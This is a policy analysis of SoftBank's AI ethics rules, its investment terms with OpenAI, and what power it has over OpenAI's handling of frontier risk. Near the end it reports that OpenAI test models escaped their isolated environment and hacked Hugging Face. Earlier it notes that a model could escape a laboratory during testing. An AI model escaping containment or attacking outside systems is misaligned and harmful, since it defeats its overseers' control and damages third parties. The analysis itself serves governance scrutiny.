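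The questionnaire also asked how companies protect unreleased model weights. SoftBank Corp. answered in general terms that it restricts access to highly confidential information and uses encryption and multi-factor authentication as needed. Asked whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, it answered only "We have one." These precautions may be enough for a Japanese AI model for business use, but a frontier laboratory has to expect foreign governments to try to steal its weights.

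SoftBank Corp. also reported that it had had no AI incidents and that it offered no rewards for reporting flaws. The claim of no incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts as an incident.

### SoftBank Group's own rules

In April 2024, SoftBank Group created an AI Governance Working Group that reports to a committee of directors and senior executives overseeing risk and compliance across the group. According to SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI*, the company's Legal Unit has coordinated the work since fiscal 2025, mostly by talking to group companies while respecting their autonomy.

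SoftBank Group assesses each year how its group companies handle AI. For some of them it uses the EU's AI Act as a benchmark, according to its *ソフトバンクグループのサステナビリティ* (2026). It asks strategically important companies how they use AI and reviews their policies, training and preparations for regulation. It then identifies the main problems and tracks each company's efforts to fix them. Companies that share a problem can discuss it in a forum.

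This approach suits a group of very different companies, but SoftBank Group describes neither a minimum standard for AI nor a penalty for failing to meet one. The group lists 13 other fields in which it does set minimum standards, including bribery, privacy, tax and the use of the SoftBank brand.

In 2024, SoftBank Group added a passage on "responsible AI" to its *Code of Conduct*. The passage is mainly about how employees use generative AI. They have to obey the law and company rules, protect data and take responsibility for what they generate. The code applies to subsidiaries as well as the parent. A subsidiary can write its own code but can't set lower standards, except where local law requires it.

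SoftBank Group counts responsible AI among its three most important sustainability issues, alongside climate change and its workforce. It has a target of carbon neutrality by fiscal 2030, but for AI it aims to establish "appropriate" governance through the working group's discussions. Emissions are easier to measure than AI safety, but SoftBank Group could still set a date by which every subsidiary that trains AI models must test them for certain dangers.

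The parent also has rules for its own use of AI. Its Information Security Committee reviews projects before staff develop or adopt AI internally, and the parent has separate guidelines for developers, providers and business users.

### What SoftBank Group checks when it invests

Another policy covers the companies that SoftBank Group and its Vision Funds invest in. Before investing, staff assess how a company handles responsible AI, climate change, human rights and governance, according to SoftBank Group's *Portfolio Companies' Sustainability*. They score the company on these topics and describe the risks in a memo to the investment committee. After investing, they monitor the company and encourage it to improve.

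Staff could use this process to ask OpenAI how it tests dangerous models. It is unclear whether they do, because SoftBank Group does not explain what counts as responsible AI in this process or what score would stop an investment. The policy also binds SoftBank Group as an investor, so OpenAI does not have to meet any standard in it.

Other statements suggest that frontier risk is not a priority in these checks. In SoftBank Investment Advisers' *Simon Gregory*, a compliance officer says the firm, which manages the first Vision Fund, asks companies it may invest in about AI ethics, data protection and confidentiality. Kimiwada (2026), in *Message from our Chief Sustainability Officer (CSusO)*, discusses at some length the electricity and water that data centres use, but gives AI ethics and governance one sentence. SoftBank Group's chief risk officer says his office's analysis of AI investments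 centres on funding and market risks. SoftBank may ask deeper questions in private, but these short public statements are consistent with the financial focus of the company's risk disclosure.

### Which companies have to follow which rules

| Company | SoftBank policies that apply | Its own AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp. and 80 affiliates, including SB OAI Japan, SB Intuitions and PayPay | AI Ethics Policy; most also follow the group Code of Conduct | SoftBank Corp.'s internal rules |
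| SoftBank Group | Code of Conduct; investment policy | Guidelines for developers, providers and users |
| Vision Fund 2 and its manager | Code of Conduct; investment policy | Unclear |
| LY Corporation | Code of Conduct | Basic Policy on AI Ethics |
| Arm | Code of Conduct | AI Trust Manifesto, published in 2019 |
| OpenAI | None | Preparedness Framework |

The AI Ethics Policy applied to 88 group companies in October 2025, and the current list has 80. SoftBank Corp. gives no reason for the drop, which may only reflect mergers and sales. Noetra is not on the current list.

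LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! JAPAN and LINE, set up an expert panel on AI ethics in 2021 and issued detailed internal guidelines in March 2025. Its *Basic Policy on AI Ethics* has eight principles that mostly resemble SoftBank Corp.'s. LY Corporation goes further on openness, promising to disclose the facts promptly if an incident harms society or its users. Neither company's policy sets limits on AI capabilities.

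Arm's manifesto called for strong security, less bias, AI that can explain itself and designs that put human safety first, according to Digital Watch's *SOFTBANK Group Corporation*. It is unclear whether Arm still uses the manifesto. Arm designs processors and has little control over which models its customers run on them.

OpenAI is outside SoftBank's policies because it is an investment, not a subsidiary. A shared policy is still possible when SoftBank's stake is small, since the AI Ethics Policy covers C Channel, an online marketing company in which SoftBank holds only 26.8% of the votes. But C Channel gives up little by accepting general principles. OpenAI would have good reason to resist detailed safety rules from a shareholder with about 13%.

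### How the policy differs from a frontier safety framework

The next table compares SoftBank Corp.'s system with a typical frontier safety framework. Frameworks vary between laboratories, and critics consider many of them too vague.

| | SoftBank Corp.'s system | Typical frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter rules | Sector, type of use, users and revenue | Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks |
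| Main tests | Harmful answers, bias, privacy and security flaws | What the model can do when it cooperates fully |
| When the company has to stop | A use is prohibited, or a service fails quality standards | Safeguards are too weak for the model's capabilities |
| Outside review | Experts advise; an auditor certified one service | Outside testers often examine models, usually without a veto |

SoftBank Corp.'s rules allow it to ban a use of AI or refuse to release a service. A laboratory may need to act earlier, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it. Someone could steal the weights during training, or the model could escape from the laboratory's computers during a test. A check before release would come too late to prevent either, so some frameworks require safeguards during development.

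The two systems also deal with different harms. SoftBank Corp.'s fairness principle and bias checks directly address harms such as a loan-scoring system that treats women unfairly, which a frontier safety framework does little about. Such harms are much more common than the AI-assisted biological attacks that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent.

SoftBank Corp. and the laboratories differ less on outside review than one might expect, because laboratories often invite outside testers but usually make the final decision themselves. The main difference is that SoftBank Corp.'s outside experts mostly discuss policies and individual cases, while a laboratory's outside testers work with the model itself.

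### The Seoul commitments

Neither SoftBank Group nor SoftBank Corp. signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. *Big tech pledges to undertake some AI Seoul-searching* (Wood, 2024) reported that they also promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI was one of the original 16 signatories.

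More organisations joined later, but SoftBank is not on the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which was last updated in February 2025. SoftBank's published AI policies contain no similar promise, though it could have made one elsewhere since then.

SoftBank's lack of a frontier laboratory only partly explains why it did not sign. IBM and Samsung signed, although few would count either as a leader in frontier models. Naver, SoftBank Corp.'s South Korean partner in LY Corporation, also signed. It trains its own large language models, much as SB Intuitions does in Japan.

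Signing would have changed little at SB Intuitions in 2024, because its models were too weak to cross any plausible danger threshold. But the company would have had to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous, which is easier to do honestly before it has spent a lot of money on a model that turns out to have them.

### Does a company like SoftBank Corp. need a framework?

SoftBank Corp. mostly deploys models that other companies trained, and a deployer has good reasons not to write a frontier safety framework. A deployer does not decide when training starts or stops. It usually uses a model through an online service, so it can't examine the weights or test a version without safeguards. If every business customer tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, they would repeat the developer's work at great cost and probably do it worse.

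A deployer can limit what an AI agent can reach, and decide which actions need a person's approval and who reads the logs. It can also report strange behaviour to the laboratory and keep a way to switch the model off without stopping the business. SoftBank Corp.'s checks on authority, human review and monitoring suit this role.

SB Intuitions is different because it trains models from scratch and has published the weights of some of them. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't take them back or stop anyone from retraining the model. A full framework would still be excessive for models this far behind the frontier, and a short rule would be enough for now. For example, SB Intuitions could promise to run dangerous-capability tests on any model that matches the best frontier models of a year earlier in programming or science, and to finish the tests before publishing the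 weights.

Other developers may already have published models that are just as capable, which is a fair reason to keep this rule light. But the rule is still useful, because another model can add to the danger if its safeguards are weaker or if it works better in a particular language. For example, criminals who write to Japanese victims might find a specialised Japanese model more useful than a generally stronger foreign one.

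### What Japanese rules ask for

Japanese law puts little pressure on companies to prepare for frontier risk. Parliament passed the country's first AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, sets duties for companies that use AI. They must try to use AI actively to improve their business, and must cooperate with government measures. The law has no penalties, but the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance. One Asia Lawyers Group notes press reports that the government may also name the companies.

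The details are in guidelines that are not legally binding. In December 2025 the government listed ten things that everyone working with AI should consider: human-centredness, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. SoftBank Corp.'s seven principles cover all of them except fair competition. They overlap because the government took its list from principles it had published in 2019, three years before SoftBank Corp. wrote its policy. A Japanese company that follows this approach will have an ethics policy rather than a frontier safety framework.

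The guidelines ask developers and users of AI to assess the risk that criminals will exploit it and to take precautions. A separate guide for businesses, which SoftBank Corp. says features its governance work, has covered AI agents and robots since March 2026. But these documents leave companies to decide how much safety is enough.

Japan's rules could become stricter. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to keep reviewing the AI law, and parliamentary committees have asked the government to consider regulation if existing rules can't address new risks. Some duties are already binding elsewhere. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws impose duties on OpenAI as the developer, but none on SoftBank Group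 as its shareholder.

### An agent that buys parts

Two imaginary cases show how SoftBank's policies might work in practice. In the first, SB OAI Japan sells a manufacturer an AI agent that buys spare parts. The agent tracks the manufacturer's inventory, compares suppliers and places any order below ¥1 million without human approval.

Read literally, SoftBank Corp.'s first principle forbids this sale. SB OAI Japan has to follow the policy, under which people should use AI only as an aid to their decisions. Here the agent isn't aiding a human decision, because nobody decides on the individual orders.

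SoftBank Corp. could reply that a manager decided to use the agent and chose the spending limit, so the agent is carrying out the manager's decision. The company's internal checks fit this looser reading, because staff verify only that the design allows a person to review or change important decisions. An agent with a log and a stop button might pass even if nobody ever opened the log.

SoftBank Corp.'s own plans are hard to reconcile with the literal reading. In 2025 it wanted to automate more than 100 million workflows. Checking each of them once, for one minute, would take more than 800 people a full year. The company also revised the policy in July 2026, five months after SB OAI Japan started building its service on a platform for agents, so it had a chance to change the sentence.

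The looser reading becomes less convincing as agents make more choices, because the manager then decides less of the outcome. A bank's standing order carries out the account holder's decision, since it pays the same amount to the same person every month. The purchasing agent, however, chooses the supplier, the price and the timing.

An April 2026 guide to legal liability from Japan's economy ministry treats AI that assists a person separately from AI that people rely on to act in their place. SoftBank Corp. could make the same distinction in its policy by dropping the claim that all AI is an aid and listing the decisions an agent may make alone, the limits on each, and the person who checks the results. The policy would then be easier to enforce and would describe the product more accurately.

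Even a better principle would leave the manufacturer free to change the agent's settings later. The policy covers the officers and employees of SB OAI Japan. SoftBank Corp. also lends the venture sales staff and engineers, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Partnership summary*, and they work under the same policy. The manufacturer does not have to follow it, and could raise the limit to ¥100 million once the agent is running, unless the contract or the software prevents this.

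### A model that can break into networks

In the second case, OpenAI trains a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer networks and exploit them without human help. SoftBank's ethics policies would have no effect before release. OpenAI would follow its own Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version requires safeguards before the company deploys such a model. SoftBank Group could raise the matter in its regular dialogue with companies it has invested in, but its policy does not require it to do so, or require OpenAI to listen.

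SoftBank's companies might be among the first in Japan to use the model after its release, because their agreement with OpenAI gives them priority access. SoftBank Corp., a telecoms company, treats telecoms as a high-risk sector, so under the policy its executives would probably review a new service that used the model on its network. They could restrict the model or refuse to use it.

SB OAI Japan's patching service needs a model that is good at finding flaws, and attackers may soon have similar models, so refusing to use one would not necessarily be the safest choice. The venture could instead limit access to a few vetted specialists, record everything the model does and require a person's approval before it tests an attack on a live system. SoftBank Corp.'s review process could lead to precautions like these if the reviewers recognised the danger.

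A routine upgrade is the more worrying possibility. OpenAI might offer the new model as a replacement for an older one that already runs in dozens of SoftBank services, including some that staff classified as low-risk. SoftBank Corp.'s published criteria would not require a new review of those services just because the new model was better at hacking.

SoftBank Corp. could close this gap without running any capability tests. Whenever a laboratory announced that a new model had crossed one of the laboratory's danger thresholds, SoftBank Corp. could treat every service using that model as high-risk until staff had reviewed the service again. The rule would depend on the laboratory testing properly and publishing the result, but it would take little work and would apply to models from any supplier.

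## Whether SoftBank's deals contain a safety condition

The terms SoftBank Group has published for its OpenAI investments include no safety condition. The full contracts are private and could include one, but SoftBank Group would probably have announced a condition that could stop a payment. In 2025, for example, it announced that $20 billion depended on a condition about OpenAI's corporate structure.

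### What counts as a safety condition

A safety condition is a binding term in a financing or supply deal under which the recipient can lose money, computing power or access because of how it handles the risks of frontier AI.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition for closing | The investor pays only if outside testers have examined the laboratory's newest model. |
| Staged payment | The investor pays the second half once the laboratory can protect its model weights from well-funded thieves. |
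| Continuing promise | The laboratory promises to follow its frontier safety framework, and the investor can demand its money back if it doesn't. |
| Right to information | The laboratory must report serious safety incidents within three days, or the next payment waits. |
| Limit on use | A data centre owner can cut off a customer that trains a model above an agreed capability without agreed safeguards. |

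A condition for closing applies only once, before the investor pays. If the investor pays in stages, it can still withhold the later payments. A continuing promise can last for years, but the investor may have to go to court to enforce it, because the laboratory already has the money. A right to information meets the definition only if the laboratory loses something when it fails to provide the information. Even without a penalty, the right can be useful, because an investor can't enforce a promise without knowing that the laboratory broke it.

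Companies often say that they share a commitment to safety, but such a statement is not a safety condition. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft described their work together as "grounded in our shared commitment to safety" (OpenAI, 2025). The statement appeared in an announcement of a non-binding memorandum, and neither company would have lost anything by ignoring it.

Financial protections are binding, but they cover investment losses rather than safety. SoftBank Group's 2025 deal with OpenAI promised it shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which generally means that if the company is sold or closes down, the investor gets its original money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a dangerous model ruined OpenAI, the preference might save some of SoftBank Group's money, but it would not give OpenAI a reason to test the model more carefully beforehand.

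### The $20 billion condition of March 2025

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes two payments, both including money from co-investors:

1. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April 2025.
2. It would receive another $30 billion in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would receive only $10 billion.

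OpenAI's economic waterfall, the rules for who gets paid first and how much each owner can receive, had capped investors' returns and entitled the company's non-profit parent to profits above the cap. The recapitalisation replaced this arrangement with ordinary shareholdings, which have no cap. SoftBank Group therefore had a financial reason to want the recapitalisation.

Under the condition, OpenAI would have lost $20 billion in funding if it had missed the deadline, including about $12.5 billion of SoftBank Group's own money. SoftBank Group would have owed $10 billion in December instead of the $22.5 billion it paid.

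To meet the condition, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement and had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had balked at an earlier plan to remove the non-profit from control. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) under which the non-profit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI reorganised the next day. In November SoftBank's board approved the $22.5 billion payment, according to Caproasia's *SoftBank Group Chairman Masayoshi Son*.

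The reorganisation affected who controls OpenAI, so it may well matter for safety, but SoftBank Group's condition was about money. OpenAI could have met the published condition with a plan that ended the non-profit's control. Public officials, not SoftBank, insisted that the non-profit keep control.

The episode still shows that an investor can attach terms that matter. OpenAI accepted a deal in which half the money depended on a change to its basic structure, and it made the change within seven months. A safety condition could likewise set a clear outcome, a deadline and a smaller payment if the laboratory fails to meet them. The smaller payment is useful because a threat to pay less is more credible than a threat to abandon the deal.

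However, OpenAI wanted to restructure before SoftBank made its offer. The condition rewarded OpenAI for finishing a restructuring it had started, whereas a serious safety condition might require it to delay a profitable model. The 2025 deal is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will accept demanding conditions, but weaker evidence that it would accept one it disliked.

### "Customary closing conditions"

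The published terms of the February 2026 deal contain no similar condition. Its three tranches were subject only to "customary closing conditions", and a stock market listing could bring the later two forward. SoftBank Group left the final terms to its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, within limits the board set.

Amazon invested in the same funding round, and its contract gives a good idea of what "customary" means. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the agreement for $35 billion of its $50 billion investment, with some passages blacked out. The legible conditions are fairly ordinary. Amazon has to pay only if:

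- OpenAI's statements about itself in the contract are still true, apart from errors too small to matter;
- OpenAI has kept its promises in the deal documents;
- OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer has signed a certificate confirming both of these points;
- regulators have given the necessary approvals, and no law or court order forbids the purchase;
- OpenAI has not agreed to sell itself and is not in insolvency proceedings.

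Conditions like these protect a buyer from paying for a company that has changed since the contract was signed. They could involve safety indirectly. For example, share purchase agreements often include a statement that the company obeys the law, and California law now requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. But under Amazon's contract, most untrue statements excuse Amazon from paying only if they would have a "Material Adverse Effect", which usually means serious and lasting damage to the business. A single breach of the framework would probably not meet that standard.

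It is less clear whether the blacked-out passages contain a safety condition. They cover two conditions about commercial agreements, a milestone that would require Amazon to pay, and certain "Specified Events" that could delay the purchase. OpenAI must tell Amazon about any such event within two business days of its senior managers finding out. A serious safety incident could be one of these events, but so could a lawsuit or a dispute with a regulator.

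Some journalists guessed that the hidden milestone was achieving AGI, according to GeekWire. Altman seemed to reject a related idea when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." If AGI did trigger the payment, the term would be nearly the opposite of a safety condition, because it would reward OpenAI for building a more capable model whether or not it was safe.

SoftBank Group probably signed the same main share purchase agreement as Amazon, since both bought preferred shares in the same round. Amazon also has a separate, private "Investment Letter" with OpenAI, and SoftBank Group may have a similar side agreement.

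SoftBank Group's silence is fairly good evidence against some kinds of safety condition. In 2025 the company told its shareholders about a condition that could change the size of a payment. A safety test that could cancel a $10 billion tranche would have mattered just as much to them, and few people would call it "customary". The silence is much weaker evidence against a right to information or a general promise to act responsibly, because companies seldom mention such details when they announce a deal.

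More of the terms may become public if OpenAI lists its shares, since American companies generally have to publish important contracts when they list. OpenAI filed confidential draft paperwork in June 2026 but had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

### SoftBank's investment guidelines

SoftBank Group says it has had a Portfolio Company Governance and Investment Guidelines Policy since 2020. According to its *Corporate Governance Report* (2025), the policy exists because assessing the sustainability risks and opportunities of portfolio companies should help them grow. SoftBank's pre-investment checks, which include a score for responsible AI, fit this approach.

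These checks are not a safety condition, because a company loses nothing if its practices get worse after SoftBank Group has invested. SoftBank Group could turn a check into a condition by writing the important answers into the contract. For instance, if OpenAI said during the check that outside experts tested its models, SoftBank Group could make the next tranche depend on those tests continuing. SoftBank Group has not mentioned such a step in its public descriptions of the policy.

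SoftBank Vision Fund's *Making responsible and ethical AI a priority* gives advice on AI ethics through examples from four of the fund's portfolio companies. The recommendation system at Meesho, an Indian online marketplace, kept showing customers the same kinds of products, so the company changed it to give new products a reasonable number of views. Icertis, a contract software company, made its chief counsel responsible for checking that it had the right to use its training data. These are sensible practices, but the companies adopted them on their own initiative, and the article does not require other companies to do the same. The practices also have little to do with frontier risk.

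### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI has come closer to containing a safety condition than SoftBank Group's deals have. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025 and had rights to use its technology. Under the "AGI clause", those rights could end or change once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. According to Fortune (2025), only OpenAI could make that declaration, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would make it too early.

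The AGI clause made Microsoft's access depend on how capable a model was. Microsoft would have lost the same rights whether OpenAI built AGI carefully or recklessly. The clause also restricted the investor, not the laboratory. It was therefore not a safety condition as defined here, though it might still have reduced risk by keeping an extremely powerful technology out of one company's commercial licence.

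OpenAI and Microsoft revised the clause in October 2025. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's rights to models and products last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

Those four words are the nearest thing to a safety condition in the published terms of these deals. If the contract made Microsoft's access to later models depend on having the guardrails, it would meet the definition, as a limit on use. But the announcement does not specify what the guardrails are, who must provide them or what happens if they are missing. The expert panel had a clearer job. A safety condition could use a panel in the same way, since an investor and a laboratory will often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and neither is neutral when billions of dollars depend on the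 answer.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the new version as simpler and more predictable. According to The Decoder, the new version dropped the AGI clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. It is unclear whether it kept the wording about guardrails.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or before Microsoft built it into a product. According to Microsoft (2023), several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through these reviews, which involved looking for capabilities the developers did not yet know about.

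This process has much more to do with frontier risk than anything SoftBank Group has published. It gave a major investor a role in examining dangerous models before release. It was a safety condition if the board could block a release or keep a model out of Microsoft's products, but closer to a right to information if the board could only advise. It is unclear from Microsoft's description which power the board had.

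Investors may not be more careful than laboratories. In February 2023, Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, launched a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, but Microsoft released it anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. The answers were more embarrassing than dangerous, but the case shows that an investor with a product to launch may disregard a laboratory's warning. SoftBank Group sells OpenAI's products in Japan, so it could face a similar temptation.

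### Terms among Anthropic's investors

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it presents itself as especially concerned with safety. According to Fortune (2026), Google committed up to $40 billion more to the company in April 2026, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. A deal structured this way could easily include a safety condition, but it is unclear what the milestones are, and investors more often use targets such as revenue.

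Anthropic has put its main protections in its own structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. A company organised by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

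These rules limit investors' power over the laboratory but place no safety condition on how it uses their money. They could stop a shareholder from forcing Anthropic to release an unsafe model, but they would not give investors any power to object if Anthropic's own leaders wanted to release one. The trust might object, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

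None of the published terms from Amazon, Google or Microsoft clearly makes funding depend on safety, so SoftBank Group is not unusual. This makes it less likely that SoftBank Group's private contracts include such a condition, and harder to single the company out for criticism.

### The case for relying on OpenAI's own rules

SoftBank Group's best defence is that it did not need a safety condition, because it chose a laboratory whose mission and safety rules it accepts. This has some support in its 2025 announcement, where SoftBank called OpenAI its "most important partner" and cited OpenAI's progress towards AGI and its mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

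The defence has merit. OpenAI employs people to test frontier models, so its Preparedness Framework is likely to be better than anything SoftBank Group's finance staff would write. Investors also commonly back managers they trust and leave technical decisions to them. And a badly designed condition could make things worse. If a payment depended on passing a test, OpenAI would have a reason to choose an easy one or to interpret a borderline result generously.

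But the defence succeeds only if SoftBank Group examined the rules it was relying on. Its announcements mention OpenAI's mission but not the framework. People who share the mission of benefiting humanity can disagree widely about how much testing a model needs, so SoftBank Group could endorse the mission without having judged the rules adequate. It may have studied the rules privately.

OpenAI writes the framework and can change it after SoftBank Group has paid, so an investor relying on it also needs to find later versions acceptable. OpenAI published a new version in April 2025, within weeks of signing the $40 billion deal. Nothing in the published terms would have let SoftBank withhold the December payment if it disagreed with the new version.

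Finally, OpenAI has to follow the rules when doing so is expensive. Outside pressure matters most here, since a laboratory needs little encouragement to take free precautions. California law now applies some pressure, which helps SoftBank Group's case, but the maximum fine for a violation is only a ten-thousandth of one of SoftBank Group's 2026 tranches.

SoftBank Group could have trusted OpenAI's rules and still included a safety condition in its deal. Amazon's contract requires a senior OpenAI executive to certify certain facts before each purchase. SoftBank Group could have asked for one more line in such a certificate, stating that OpenAI had followed its published framework since the previous tranche. OpenAI would have kept full control of the rules, and SoftBank Group would not have needed to run any tests.

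OpenAI could make such a certificate less meaningful by weakening the framework before signing. SoftBank Group could reduce that problem by naming a particular version of the framework in the contract and requiring notice of any change. It paid the last of its agreed tranches in October 2026, so adding such a term would now require a new deal or OpenAI's consent to change an old one.

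## What power SoftBank has over OpenAI's handling of risk

SoftBank Group owns about 13% of OpenAI but has no published power to appoint a director, block a decision or stop the release of a model. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, appoints every director, and one of its committees can halt releases on safety grounds. SoftBank Group can still put pressure on OpenAI as a funder, landlord and business partner, but doing so would usually hurt SoftBank too.

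### Shares, votes, influence and control

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's value. It usually carries votes too, but a company can issue shares that carry no vote on particular questions, such as who sits on the board. An investor has influence if the company's leaders take its wishes into account, for whatever reason, and control if it can get its way when they disagree, normally because it can replace them.

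The Foundation controls OpenAI with less than a quarter of the shares. The October 2025 figures below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*.

| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Share in late 2026 | Directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About 22% (estimate) | All |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 23% (estimate) | None |
| SoftBank Group | Part of the remaining 47% | About 13% | None known |

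The two estimates assume that the Foundation and Microsoft bought nothing in the February 2026 funding round and that OpenAI receives all $122 billion of it. New investors would then own about 14% of the company, and everyone else's share would shrink proportionally.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General gives it the "sole" power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. It can also remove them, but the word "sole" is not used for that power, so other shareholders might also be able to vote a director out. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

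OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, except in some acquisitions, so it could not offer SoftBank Group such a vote in return for more money on its own. The Foundation keeps these powers for as long as it holds its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

### What SoftBank's shares carry

SoftBank Group says the OpenAI shares it bought in 2026 were preferred shares, which turn into common shares automatically if OpenAI lists on a stock market. Its announcement does not mention a board seat, an observer (someone who attends board meetings without voting), vetoes or a right to information.

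SoftBank Group almost certainly has no board seat, because none of the ten people OpenAI has named as directors since the restructuring works for it. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026 and run companies that are important OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. SoftBank Group could have a board observer, as Microsoft, another large investor, did for several months until July 2024.

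Whether SoftBank Group has vetoes or information rights is less clear. Large investors in private companies usually negotiate for regular financial reports and a veto over changes to their own shares, so SoftBank Group probably has similar rights. Neither would help it much with frontier risk, because OpenAI could leave strange behavior in a model test out of a financial report, and SoftBank Group could not use a veto over changes to preferred shares to stop a release.

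Events in the summer of 2026 show what an investor might want to know about OpenAI's handling of risk. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". SoftBank Group paid OpenAI $10 billion four days later.

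It is unclear whether OpenAI had told SoftBank Group about the activity. Knowing might not have changed anything, since SoftBank Group had already signed a contract to pay. It paid another $10 billion in October, when the attack was public knowledge.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because they oversee charities. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of promises. The most important ones for safety appear in both the California memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

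- **Only the mission counts.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- **The Foundation keeps the safety committee.** The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The California memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety.
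- **The committee can stop a release.** It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- **The chair is partly separate from the company.** Zico Kolter, the current chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

If the committee wants to delay a model for three months, and the delay would reduce the value of SoftBank Group's stake by billions of dollars, the directors are not allowed to give that loss any weight under the first promise.

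But directors can still consider investors' interests in many decisions that affect safety less obviously, such as setting budgets, signing data centre leases or choosing when to list the company. A tight budget could leave too few people to test a model properly, and a planned listing could make managers reluctant to report a problem. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions the rule covers.

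People also disagree about whether the Foundation uses its powers. When the restructuring went through, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. Its requests for more information had delayed others.

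Two delays show that the committee is more than a formality, although their length and the reasons for them are not public. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board, but it had not named one by September.

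### An investor who wants more caution

The same rules would limit SoftBank Group if it wanted OpenAI to be more careful. If it asked the directors to hold back a model that could break into computer networks, on the grounds that a disaster would wipe out its investment, they would have to ignore that concern because it is a shareholder's financial interest. They could hold the model back because it endangered people, and SoftBank Group could send them evidence of the danger. In principle, though, the same evidence would deserve equal consideration if it came from a university researcher.

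A financial threat is a harder case. If SoftBank Group refused to invest another $10 billion unless OpenAI delayed the model, the directors would have to ignore the threat on a strict reading of the rule. But OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission, so they might argue that they can consider the threat because losing $10 billion would harm the mission. They could make the same argument if an investor threatened to leave unless OpenAI released the model sooner.

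In practice, an investor would find it easier to stop a release than to speed one up. The safety committee can already stop a release, so SoftBank Group would only have to persuade the committee to use that power. An investor who wanted a faster release would have to persuade the committee to accept a risk it thought too high.

Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Unless it has signed that right away, SoftBank Group is one of the few shareholders that could sue alone. It would probably lose, because courts rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision. A lawsuit would also be far too slow to stop a release planned for a month later, but it could force OpenAI to hand over documents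 about how it made the decision.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI had expected to list its shares in 2026 but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

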